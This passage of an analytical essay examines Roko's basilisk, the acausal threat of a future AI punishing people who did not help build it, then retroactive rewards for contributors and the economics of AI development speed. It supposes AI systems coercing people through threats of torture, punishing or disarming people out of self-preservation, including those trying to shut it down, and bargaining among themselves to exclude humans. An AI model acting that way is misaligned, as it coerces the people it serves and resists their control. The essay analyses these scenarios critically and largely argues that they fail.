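Roko took this as an argument against building that kind of AI. He wanted Yudkowsky's plan changed so that the AI could not threaten people who were trying to reduce existential risk. One commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He suggested that donors who were already worried buy a lottery ticket and promise to donate any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible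 outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

Popular retellings direct the threat at engineers who don't help, rather than donors who give too little, and turn a reason not to build the AI into a reason to build it. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, for example, a programmer decides to work on AI for fear that future AIs will punish people who did not help them gain power. If this version worked, it would remedy free-riding among engineers.

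### How could an AI threaten people before it exists?

A future AI cannot send anyone a message today, so it could only make an acausal threat. Such a threat requires no contact and works because the victim predicts what the threatener will do.

In the standard illustration, Alice is alive now and Bob is a computer program that someone will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain that someone will run Bob, she has a reason to leave him the money.

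Whether Bob would punish her depends on how he makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either left the money or kept it. Punishing her would use resources and could not change what she did, so if Bob follows this theory, he leaves her alone. Alice can see that in his code too, so she keeps her money.

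Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, for situations in which two agents' choices match without either causing the other. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you might each get $10 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy reasons the same way, so you each get $1. Timeless decision theory treats your choice as settling what both of you do, so it recommends cooperating, and you each get $10.

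Roko applied this idea to threats. When Alice works out what Bob will do, she is in effect running part of his reasoning. If that reasoning leads him to punish her for refusing, she gives in. Bob may therefore do better as a program that punishes, even though each punishment comes too late to help him. Timeless decision theory seems to allow for this. But Yudkowsky had not finished a formal version of the theory, and Roko had not proved that an agent following it would give in to blackmail.

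### When would it pay to obey?

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post, works out when a selfish person should help build the AI. In its model, the AI comes into existence with probability *p*, gives helpers a reward *R* and inflicts a punishment *P* on everyone else. Helping costs *c*. A helper can therefore expect *pR* − *c*, and anyone else can expect −*pP*, so helping is better if

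*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*.

This assumes that the AI carries out its threat, which is the main point in dispute. Leaving rewards aside, let *p* now be the chance that the AI exists and can identify a particular engineer, *q* the chance that it then carries out the threat, *L* the engineer's loss if it does, and *c* the cost of full effort. The threat will motivate a selfish engineer only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

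Suppose that *p* is 10 percent and the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as the effort. The engineer should then obey if *q* is more than 1 percent, since 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000*c* = *c*. Even an engineer who is 98 percent sure that the AI would not punish them should obey. This helps explain why the argument can frighten people who think it is probably wrong. A few months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. If that is the value of *p* × *q*, the expected loss in this example is 2*c*, which is twice as bad as the effort of obeying.

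But *p* depends on several conditions. The engineer may be dead by the time the AI exists, so in many versions the AI punishes a simulated copy instead. Someone must build such an AI, it must be able to reconstruct the engineer accurately, and the engineer must regard the copy's suffering as their own. If each condition has a 10 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, *p* is only 1 in 1,000. Even certain punishment would then, at most, offset the effort of helping. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* avoids the need for copies by supposing that an AI in 2040 searches historical records to find out who helped. That makes *p* larger, but it doesn't explain why the AI would punish anyone.

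### Why would the AI carry out the threat?

Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people, because punishment can't change when it was built. A court may punish one thief to deter others, but the AI has to be created only once, so afterward there is nobody left to deter. Anger seems to have made the threats credible in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, but an AI would need some motive that made its own threat credible, and its designers would have no obvious reason to give it one.

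A benevolent AI would also count its victims' suffering as a harm. Yudkowsky said there was about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped create it. He added that if he expected a particular design to do so, he would build a different AI.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* suggests self-preservation as a motive for punishment. Self-preservation might lead an AI to disarm people who were still trying to shut it down, but it gives the AI no reason to pursue a retired engineer who had worked short hours. If *q* is one in a million, the expected loss in the first example falls to one ten-thousandth of the cost of the effort.

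### Could the AI commit itself in advance?

An AI could overcome this problem by making a binding commitment to punish people, but the commitment could influence engineers only if they knew about it while deciding how hard to work. An AI that does not exist yet cannot show them such a commitment, and by the time it can, they will have already decided.

Roko tries to get around this by supposing that the victim can predict the commitment. Alice can do so because she has Bob's source code, but nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. The AI does best if people believe the threat and work hard, and it then avoids the effort of punishing anyone. If engineers cannot tell an AI that will punish them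 from one that won't, the AI gains nothing by committing to punish them.

The LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* finds the standard objections inconclusive. It argues that a human needs to understand only a superintelligence's reasoning about whether to punish, not its whole mind, and that this reasoning is simple. But an engineer can understand the argument for punishment without knowing whether the AI will accept it, and can imagine an AI that considers the argument and rejects it as easily as one that accepts it. The post concedes that if the AI could discard this reasoning, a human who had thought it sound would have been mistaken.

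The same post suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a few of the possible universes in which it exists. But it would save them only by reducing *q*. If the AI punished people in one universe out of 1,000, *q* would be 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent required for the threat to work in the first example.

### Refusing to be blackmailed

In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said that people should accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. If an AI can predict an engineer well enough to threaten them, it can also predict that they will refuse. The threat would then achieve nothing, so the AI has no reason to make it.

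In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, one user objected that a blackmailer might commit to punishing people even when it had no incentive to, because this would make its threats more effective. But the victim can adopt a policy too, as Yudkowsky has explained with a game in which two players can share $10 if they agree on how to split it. If one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, the other can agree with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for an equal split would have been better. The same logic suggests giving nothing to someone with no fair claim to anything.

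Yudkowsky admitted that he had no formal proof that ignoring blackmail was the right policy, and a frightened person may not manage to stick to it. But if most people refused, the AI would need a lot of resources to carry out its threat. If only 1 person in 100 obeyed, it would have to punish 99 people for each one it persuaded to help.

### What would the AI want people to do?

An engineer who decided to obey would also have to guess what the AI wanted, because people have imagined AIs with conflicting demands. Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to protect humanity. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the blogger Ziz LaSota came to fear the reverse, writing that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concludes that a rational believer would speed up AI, and suggests that one who worked on AI safety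 might consider resigning.

Suppose that a second AI would punish engineers for recklessly speeding up development, and that *p*′, *q*′ and *L*′ are its versions of the same three quantities. Helping the first AI now pays only if

*pqL* > *c* + *p*′*q*′*L*′.

If the two AIs are equally likely to exist, equally likely to punish and equally harsh, the threats cancel out and the engineer is left with only the burden of the work. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that AIs capable of acausal bargaining could also cooperate with one another instead of making rival demands. But they might just as well agree to leave humans alone. The paper considers this too, but raises the concern that humans may be too simple for such an agreement to protect them, much as people exclude animals from their bargains. Nobody has enough evidence about such minds to say which agreement they would reach.

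Pascal's wager, an argument by the 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, also faces the problem of rival demands. Pascal argued that people should live as Christians even if they doubt that God exists, because an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any finite loss. Critics reply that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish people for believing out of self-interest. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and said the same objection defeats it.

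The basilisk's punishment is usually finite, so the exact probabilities matter, unlike in Pascal's argument. But a believer can always imagine a worse punishment. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is one in a million, the threat works again once *L* is more than 10 million times *c*. A stranger could therefore get anyone who accepts this reasoning to do almost anything by describing a bad enough punishment.

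*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the basilisk differs from invented gods because the AI could arise on this planet within decades. This is a fair point about *p*, since a powerful AI is much more plausible than most such gods. But the AI may have no reason to punish anyone, and an engineer who knows that it will exist still doesn't know what it will want.

### What if developers built the punishment in?

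In another version of the idea, human developers program the AI to punish everyone who did not help them. This needs no unusual decision theory, and *q* could be high because the AI would be designed to punish. Engineers might then join the project for fear that others would finish it without them.

However, the threat would be weak until many people had joined. Suppose that the AI's chance of being built rises in proportion to the share of engineers working on it, from zero if nobody joins to 10 percent if everybody does. Suppose also that the AI, if built, would certainly punish those who stayed out, and that the punishment would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of joining. If 1 percent of engineers have joined, the AI has a 0.1 percent chance of being built, and the expected punishment equals the burden of joining. A selfish engineer should therefore join only if more than 1 percent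 have joined. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* describes the same feedback, in which people who believe that the AI is coming help to build it and so make it more likely.

There are two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. Nobody is punished in either, but each person who joins gives up *c*. Unless the AI brings them benefits worth at least *c*, they would all be better off if nobody joined. This is a stag hunt in which refusing is the cooperative choice.

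The first 1 percent of engineers would have to join before the threat gave them a selfish reason to. Each could leave that to the others, so the free-rider problem would recur among them as second-order free-riding. A project that could recruit them with pay or persuasion would already have some way to overcome free-riding, and might be able to recruit the rest the same way.

The developers would also have trouble making the threat credible. Once the AI was nearly finished, the threat would have served its purpose, and many of the people the AI was about to punish would be the developers' friends and relatives. Anyone with access to the code would have a strong reason to delete the punishment. Engineers who foresaw this would estimate *q* to be close to zero and decline to contribute.

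Besides obeying or waiting, threatened people can sue the developers, confront them as a mob, or ask the government to shut the project down. According to *Roko's basilisk*, some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI could not reconstruct them. If any of these options costs less than *c*, the threat may lead people to oppose the project or protect their privacy instead of speeding up the AI.

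An engineer who cares even a little about others has a further reason to refuse. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 engineers have already joined. One more recruit raises the chance that the AI gets built by 0.001 percentage points. Each of the roughly 9,900 people who stay out then faces a slightly higher chance of losing 1,000*c*, and their combined expected losses rise by about 99*c*. This harm is 99 times what the recruit loses by doing the work, so someone who values other people's losses at a tenth of their own should count it as 9.9*c*. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* acknowledges that its formula leaves out this kind of harm.

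### Has the idea moved anyone?

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours and banned the topic from LessWrong for more than five years. Many outsiders concluded that the forum's users believed the argument, although most commenters had rejected it. Yudkowsky later said he had thought Roko's version was wrong but feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit in exposing people to the idea. He called the deletion "a huge mistake". The ban made the idea famous and made counterarguments harder for worried readers to find.

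Some of those readers were seriously distressed. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had had terrible nightmares about such punishment, and RationalWiki's editors got emails from frightened people who knew the idea was silly but couldn't stop thinking about it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 8.8 percent said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 11.8 percent said they had only because they worried about everything, according to *Roko's basilisk*.

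Most of them worried only briefly. Of the 1,518 people who answered the survey's question about the longest they had worried about the basilisk, 93 said a day or longer and 13 said a month or longer. People with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were more likely to have felt anxious about it. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures may not hold for LessWrong's readers in general.

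There is much less evidence that the idea changed what people did. In the survey, 75 people, or 5.1 percent, said Roko's argument was correct, though a few percent of survey respondents will often agree with almost anything. These believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. But they gave only about 5 percent of the money, roughly in line with their share of respondents. People who already worry about AI may be more likely both to take the basilisk seriously and to donate, so fear of punishment may have had nothing to do with their gifts.

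The survey measured donations to an AI safety organization, which are a poor guide to whether engineers would work harder on AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues for speeding up AI but gives no example of anyone doing so out of fear. Roko himself responded by leaving LessWrong and deleting everything he had posted there.

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the reaction to the basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular have commitments that take a religious form. The basilisk caused alarm in a community that set out to perfect human reasoning and looked down on religion, yet the story closely resembles older arguments about God and hell. Roko's argument fails because the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat,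 not because of this resemblance. But the resemblance may help explain why some people remained afraid after they understood the flaw.

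## Would the promise of a later reward work better?

Engineers might work harder if, instead of fearing punishment, they expected to be rewarded later out of gratitude. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considered this in a forum note on how humanity should divide its resources if the transition to superintelligence goes well. His main answer was to ask the superintelligence, but he thought the question was worth discussing beforehand because how people expect wealth to be divided can change what they do today.

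Hubinger compared four rules for dividing the future. One gives people shares in proportion to what they already control, including AI systems. This is roughly what would happen if the present economic system continued and profits flowed to the owners of AI. An employee's shares in an AI company are a small legal claim of this kind. Under this rule, people gain by getting control of AI, even if they get it by spending less on safety.

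Another rule divides everything equally among the people alive at the time. An engineer would then get the same share whether or not they worked the weekend, so the free-rider problem would remain. Hubinger was more worried that people alive now would become oligarchs over everyone born later. Groups would also have a reason to spread their ideals and bring more like-minded people into the world. One commenter thought too little time was left before superintelligence for that to matter.

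The AI could instead use the resources wherever they do the most good, with no preference for people who already exist. Hubinger thought this was close to ideal but gave people no incentive beforehand, good or bad. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if the AI might dismantle existing people to make room for happier ones, selfish people would try to prevent that, or enjoy life while they could.

Hubinger's remaining rule divides resources in proportion to the social value each person created, as judged afterward. It is the only one of the four that rewards people for contributing to a public good. An engineer would get credit for the full value of an hour's work to everybody, instead of a tiny share of it. Hubinger thought this rule gave people the best incentives, but pointed out that the people who had done the most good might not do good with the resources they received.

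Hubinger concluded that a well-designed AI should not adopt any of the rules unchanged, and that a mixture of the last two would be best. He suggested that people who care about their own share should bet on being rewarded for their contribution, but he also regarded a future that followed only that rule as a failure.

### A reward for gambling with everyone's lives

The commenter who raised the possibility of an AI dismantling existing people also objected that paying people for what they actually achieved would encourage terrible gambles. Suppose you have two options:

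| Option | Chance that everyone dies | Chance that the world is saved | Who saves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | You |
| B | 85% | 15% | Someone else |

B is better for everyone else, and it also gives you a better chance of staying alive. But a large enough reward would lead a selfish person to choose A. Let *S* be the value to you of surviving with an ordinary share of the future, and *R* the extra value of the reward for saving the world. Option A is worth 0.10 × (*S* + *R*) to you and option B is worth 0.15 × *S*, so you do better with A if

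*R* > 0.5 × *S*.

A selfish person will therefore choose A if the reward would make their future more than one and a half times as good. Choosing A raises the risk of extinction by five percentage points, which is 400 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

A society can usually discourage reckless gambles by penalizing the people who lose them. If this gamble fails, nobody will be left to penalize or to impose the penalty. The temptation to gamble may be weak for most people, since surviving into an age of abundance could already give them nearly everything they want. It is stronger for someone who wants power, or whose plans for the world differ from what most people would choose.

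The same commenter suggested capping the reward, so that people in the top 1 percent for helpfulness get about as much as the person who saves the world. If you could earn the capped reward by helping someone else with option B, then B would be worth 0.15 × (*S* + *R*) and would beat A however large *R* was. The cap does less if you have nothing to contribute to B. The cap also gives people less reason to make an enormous sacrifice when the world needs one.

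A more direct solution is to judge people by the results they could reasonably have expected. Choosing A lowers the world's chance of survival, so it would earn nothing even if it worked. But it is hard to decide what the gambler should have believed. Suppose a developer trains a model that has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, based on the available evidence. The outcome probably depends on facts about the training method that nobody understands yet. If all goes well, an AI that later studies the method may find that it would have worked 99 times out of 100. Rewarding the developer on those odds would reward luck. The AI would have to work out what the developer knew at the time and avoid giving extra credit for overconfidence.

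Hindsight also undermines a proposal to give everyone one share and reduce it for recklessness. Someone whose actions would kill everyone in two-thirds of possible futures would keep one-third of a share. Nobody's share could fall below zero, so the AI, unlike Roko's, would never set out to make anyone suffer. But if the AI used the odds it calculated afterward, the lucky developer would lose only 1 percent. Someone who had done nothing would keep a full share, so this rule doesn't solve the free-rider problem either.

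### Impact certificates

People have tried paying for good works afterward on a much smaller scale. *Impact Markets* describes one method, impact certificates, as a form of venture capital for charity. The founder of a charitable project sells shares in it to investors who hope to make a profit. A philanthropist buys the shares from them only if the project succeeds, so the investors bear the risk of failure.

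The blog Astral Codex Ten and the company Manifold Markets tested the idea in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000, and investors funded 18 projects. According to *Impact market mini grants results*, some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others were worth far more than the investors had predicted. Five judges assessed each project's value, and the organizers paid out $31,000 (Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*).

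The investors had to rely on the funders' honesty and good judgment. In *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* (2024), the organizers of the following year's round told readers that certificates might not suit anyone who didn't trust the charities to pay what they thought the work was worth.

Certificates also encourage the same kind of gamble as option A. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* notes that a certificate for a disastrous project is worth nothing, just like one for a project that had no effect. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. On average it does $800,000 of harm. Yet if a philanthropist will pay full value for a success, the project's certificates are worth $100,000 to investors.

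Careful philanthropists could refuse to pay for lucky gambles, but one careless buyer is enough to keep the price up. Hindsight can also make a successful gamble look wiser than it was. A commenter proposed that founders put down a deposit that they would lose if their project did harm. In the example, a deposit of more than about $111,000 would make the project unprofitable, because the founder would have a 90 percent chance of losing it. Others suggested compulsory insurance. Deposits and insurance would help with ordinary damage but could not compensate anyone after an extinction.

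Denis Drescher, who helped build one of these markets, replied that prize contests have the same flaw but don't routinely cause catastrophes. He added that few investors will put significant money into a project unless it clearly matches what a major funder has said it wants. His team was prepared to cap the value of certificates and remove risky projects. This is a reasonable defense of a small charity market, but the safety record of ordinary prizes offers little reassurance about AI, where a single failure could be very large.

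A market of this kind might also reward faster AI development. *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* argues that AI progress consists largely of knowledge and software that are hard to keep from others, so markets that pay for public goods would readily fund faster progress. They would be bad at accounting for harm that appeared only much later.

### Optimism's retroactive funding

The largest experiment in paying afterward comes from Optimism, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum. It depends on free software that other people write, and it set out to reward them once their work had proved useful. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had argued that people find it easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be useful. His *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) describes how 22 judges divided $1 million among 58 projects. Two years later, in the third round,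 145 judges divided 30 million of Optimism's own tokens among 501 of 643 applicants. The tokens were worth about $90 million, according to Gitcoin, another funder of public goods.

Agreeing on what had been useful was difficult. Cuesta Cañada (2024), in *RetroPGF 3*, reports that applicants in the third round chose their own measures of success, which made their projects hard to compare. A project needed votes from at least 17 judges to be paid anything, so applicants lobbied the judges. Judges in a small poll reported receiving more than 15 private messages each on average, and some participants complained that the round was a popularity contest.

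The payments were also surprisingly even. Recipients in the top 1 percent got only about six times as much as the median recipient. Protocol Guild received the most, 660,000 tokens, but had to split them among more than 100 full-time contributors, who got about 6,000 each. People who applied as individuals received about 15,000 on average. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few ideas account for most of the progress in training efficiency. If the same is true of AI progress in general, payments this even would give researchers little reason to look for those ideas.

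A later round had a similar problem. Many judges wanted to give every useful project a little and were wary of giving any project a lot. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* roughly estimates that a large project that might get 3 to 5 percent of the money could get 5 to 10 percent by applying as five smaller ones. The review found that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging how much more, which they would need to do to reward projects in proportion to their social value. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* recommends a voting rule under which judges gain nothing by misstating their views, but even honest judges may not know what a project was worth.

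In its fourth round, Optimism tried replacing judgments about individual projects with measurements. Voting became much easier and the best projects got far more funding than the rest, but the measurements missed qualities that experts could see. After the fifth round, about 80 percent of the participants who answered a survey preferred the experts' allocations to those of non-experts. By late 2024, after five rounds, the review had no data showing that paying afterward produced better results than other kinds of funding.

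A reward can only motivate people who expect it. Many recipients in the second round had done the work for other reasons and were surprised to be paid. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* interprets their surprise as a sign that the incentive was not yet working.

Contributors had some grounds for expecting more money, because Optimism had committed 20 percent of its tokens to the program, according to *RetroPGF 2*. But in January 2026 it announced in *Season 9* (2026) that it was pausing the program for at least 12 months to concentrate on its own software and business customers. It added that it might propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million tokens still reserved for the program, about 26 times what the third round had paid. In June it indefinitely paused the Citizens' House, which had judged the rounds, according to Optimism's *Governance Update #12*. Anyone who had spent 2025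 writing free software in the hope of a later payment now had much less reason to expect one. If a promise backed by reserved tokens can become this doubtful within four years, an engineer should be very cautious about a promise that nobody has made yet and that depends on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

### Innovation prizes

A prize makes the promise more precise by announcing the task and the payment in advance. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, set a required accuracy, and appointed a board to judge the entries. Inventors could believe the offer because it was law. Even so, the clockmaker John Harrison spent years arguing with the board over whether his sea watch had met the conditions. He received the last large payment from Parliament in 1773, when he was 80.

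Prizes work best when the judge can test the result. A judge can measure how well a ship's clock keeps time, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. It is harder to test whether someone has made AI arrive sooner in a way that benefits humanity, because people may dispute the benefit for decades. A prize that pays only the first to succeed also encourages competitors to skip precautions, unless the rules require them. The organizers could demand safety tests before paying, but they would have to know which tests to demand.

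### Are promises better than threats?

Once a superintelligence exists, it gains nothing by rewarding engineers for past work or punishing them for past idleness. But a benevolent AI would have less reason to break a promise than to abandon a threat, because a reward makes someone better off. Its designers might also instruct it to repay people out of gratitude, and people would have little reason to remove that instruction.

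On the other hand, the AI has to pay everyone who responds to a promise, whereas it has no one to punish if everyone gives in to a threat. The reward must also be huge if people doubt that they will get it. If the chance of payment is 1 in 1,000, a selfish engineer will want at least 1,000 times the reward they would accept if payment were certain. Extra wealth usually matters less to people the more they have, so even an enormous sum may not be enough to persuade them.

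A promise to reward people in proportion to their contribution also requires better records than a threat to punish those who did nothing, because the AI has to know how much each person helped, not just whether they did. Optimism's judges struggled to decide how much projects had contributed, though they had just examined them. A superintelligence might do better, but it could not recover a conversation that nobody recorded, even if that conversation gave a colleague the crucial idea.

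A promised reward, like Roko's threat, can push people to act when waiting would be safer. In its popular form, the threat is to punish engineers who hold back, while a reward for results tempts them to take risks. Promised rewards are more useful for narrower tasks. For example, an AI company could set money aside to pay outsiders for each serious flaw they find in a model before its release. The company could check each flaw by reproducing it, and the outsiders would earn nothing extra by hurrying the release.

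## Is AI being developed too slowly or too fast for society's good?

Pay, penalties and promised rewards can get more effort out of contributors. More effort on speed is an improvement only if society gains more from the added speed than developers do. If developers gain more than society does, they have reason to go too fast, and ending free-riding among their engineers would make the problem worse.

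### What the developer earns and what society gains

Suppose an AI company makes an advance that earns it $20 billion. Customers who leave its rivals account for $15 billion of that, so the industry as a whole earns only $5 billion more. Users value the advance at $30 billion more than they pay for it. The advance also imposes an expected harm of *h* on other people, such as fraud victims, or on everyone if it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe.

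| Billions of dollars | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| New profit | 5 | 5 |
| Profit taken from rivals | 15 | 0 |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | 0 | 30 |
| Harm to others | 0 | −*h* |
| Total | 20 | 35 − *h* |

The company compares its gain of 20 with the cost of the work, but society should compare 35 − *h* with that cost. If *h* is 5, society gains 30, so an advance that costs 25 is worth making, but the company won't make it. This is the usual free-rider result. If *h* is 25, society gains only 10, but the company will still spend 15 to gain 20. The company's incentive is too weak when *h* is below 15 and too strong when it is above 15. If *h* is above 35, society would be better off without the advance even if the work cost nothing.

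Companies develop AI too slowly for society's good when users would gain more from faster development than rivals and outsiders would lose. An engineer who gives up weekends for humanity's sake should therefore consider the total gains and losses to society. The company's eagerness for the work is a poor guide to that total, because it may come from the prospect of taking profits from rivals.

### How much of the benefit goes to users?

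Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they captured about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation in the American economy between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If the $5 billion of new profit in the example were 2.2 percent of the total gain, users would gain about $222 billion instead of $30 billion. The company's incentive would then be too strong only if the harm exceeded $207 billion.

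Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, measured the value of speed by imagining that the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of its income, but would reach every later level of productivity a year late. Since productivity grows by about 1.8 percent a year, incomes would be 1.8 percent lower from then on. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, that loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's income. Each dollar of research therefore brings society about $13.30.

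The figure falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive, and to about $4 if the cost includes all the new equipment needed to put the ideas to use. Failed projects count as costs, and profits that one company takes from another cancel out. These figures are averages, and the next dollar of research may return less. But a company will normally stop investing when another dollar of research earns it only about a dollar, so society would still gain from more research unless the next dollar were much less productive than the average.

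*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) also argues that innovation usually gets too little reward and that overly strict AI rules would make this worse. The historical record is good evidence that users gain a lot from innovation, but it contains no invention that caused the kind of catastrophe some researchers fear from AI, so it gives no estimate of *h* for the most powerful AI systems.

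### When several companies chase the same discovery

In 1979, the economist Glenn Loury modeled companies competing for a discovery when the first to make it takes the whole reward. Each company ignores how its own research reduces its rivals' chances. Loury found that, for any given number of competitors, each spends more on research than is best for society. If anyone can join the race, too many companies may do so. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that such competition can also make research too fast.

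Suppose two companies will finish on the same day, each with an even chance of winning a market lead worth $300 million. Either could spend $50 million to finish a day earlier and be sure of winning it, which would raise its expected winnings by $150 million. If having the discovery a day sooner is worth $1 million to society, the spending wastes $49 million. If both companies spend the money, neither gets ahead and together they waste $99 million.

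Loury's result is strongest when the winner's reward is close to the discovery's full value to society. When users keep most of the value, as Nordhaus found, the company's reward is too small because it leaves out what users gain, but too large because it includes what the company takes from rivals. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the rivals are. Suppose that the $30 billion benefit to users in the example comes from five years of use, but a rival would have released the same thing three months later. The company's speed then gives users only three months of benefit, or $1.5 billion. That is much less than the $15 billion taken from rivals, so the company's incentive would be too strong even if the advance harmed nobody. AI companies often release similar models within months of one another, so average returns to research probably overstate the value of one company's speed.

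A race can be too fast for the labs in it without being too fast for society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the speed of racing labs with the speed that would be best for the labs as a group, leaving out users' gains and outsiders' losses.

### How large is the expected harm?

A small chance of killing everyone is enough to outweigh large profits. If we value a life at $1 million, *h* reaches $15 billion when an advance causes 15,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 530,000 chance of human extinction equals about that many expected deaths. But lives saved count equally, so an advance that also prevented 15,000 deaths by improving medicine would cancel the harm.

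Expert estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than 1 in 530,000, although they concern AI as a whole rather than a single advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes 15 percent for catastrophes in general, and notes that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent. Some disagreement is to be expected, because these are judgments about something that has never happened.

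Even an accurate estimate of the total risk is not enough to determine *h*, because *h* includes only the risk that speed adds. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone whether it arrives in 2030 or 2031, developing it a year earlier adds no risk. If another year of safety work would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, developing it a year earlier adds 80 million expected deaths. People who agree about the total risk can therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

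### How many lives would delay cost?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential papers on both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though each second of delay in settling space prevents a vast number of possible future lives. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

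Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse aging. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

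(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the answer depends on the starting risk, how quickly safety work reduces it, and how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom's best waiting times include these:

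| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% yearly discounting | 3% discounting, and life twice as good afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never | Launch now |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

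The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10 percent fall lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. Discounting the future favors waiting because most of the extra years of life are centuries away, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is immediate. But if life would also be much better after the launch, discounting favors launching sooner.

The short waits also depend on an unrealistic death rate. Without discounting, the model's rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to

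(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year, the rule is to launch at a risk of 18.6 percent, which takes about eight months to reach from 20 percent. But a death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. With the actual rate, about 0.78 percent, the rule is to wait until the risk is 6.2 percent, which takes about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Still, correcting this one number turns a case for waiting months into a case for waiting many years.

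Counting future generations would favor safety even more, as *Astronomical Waste* argues. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

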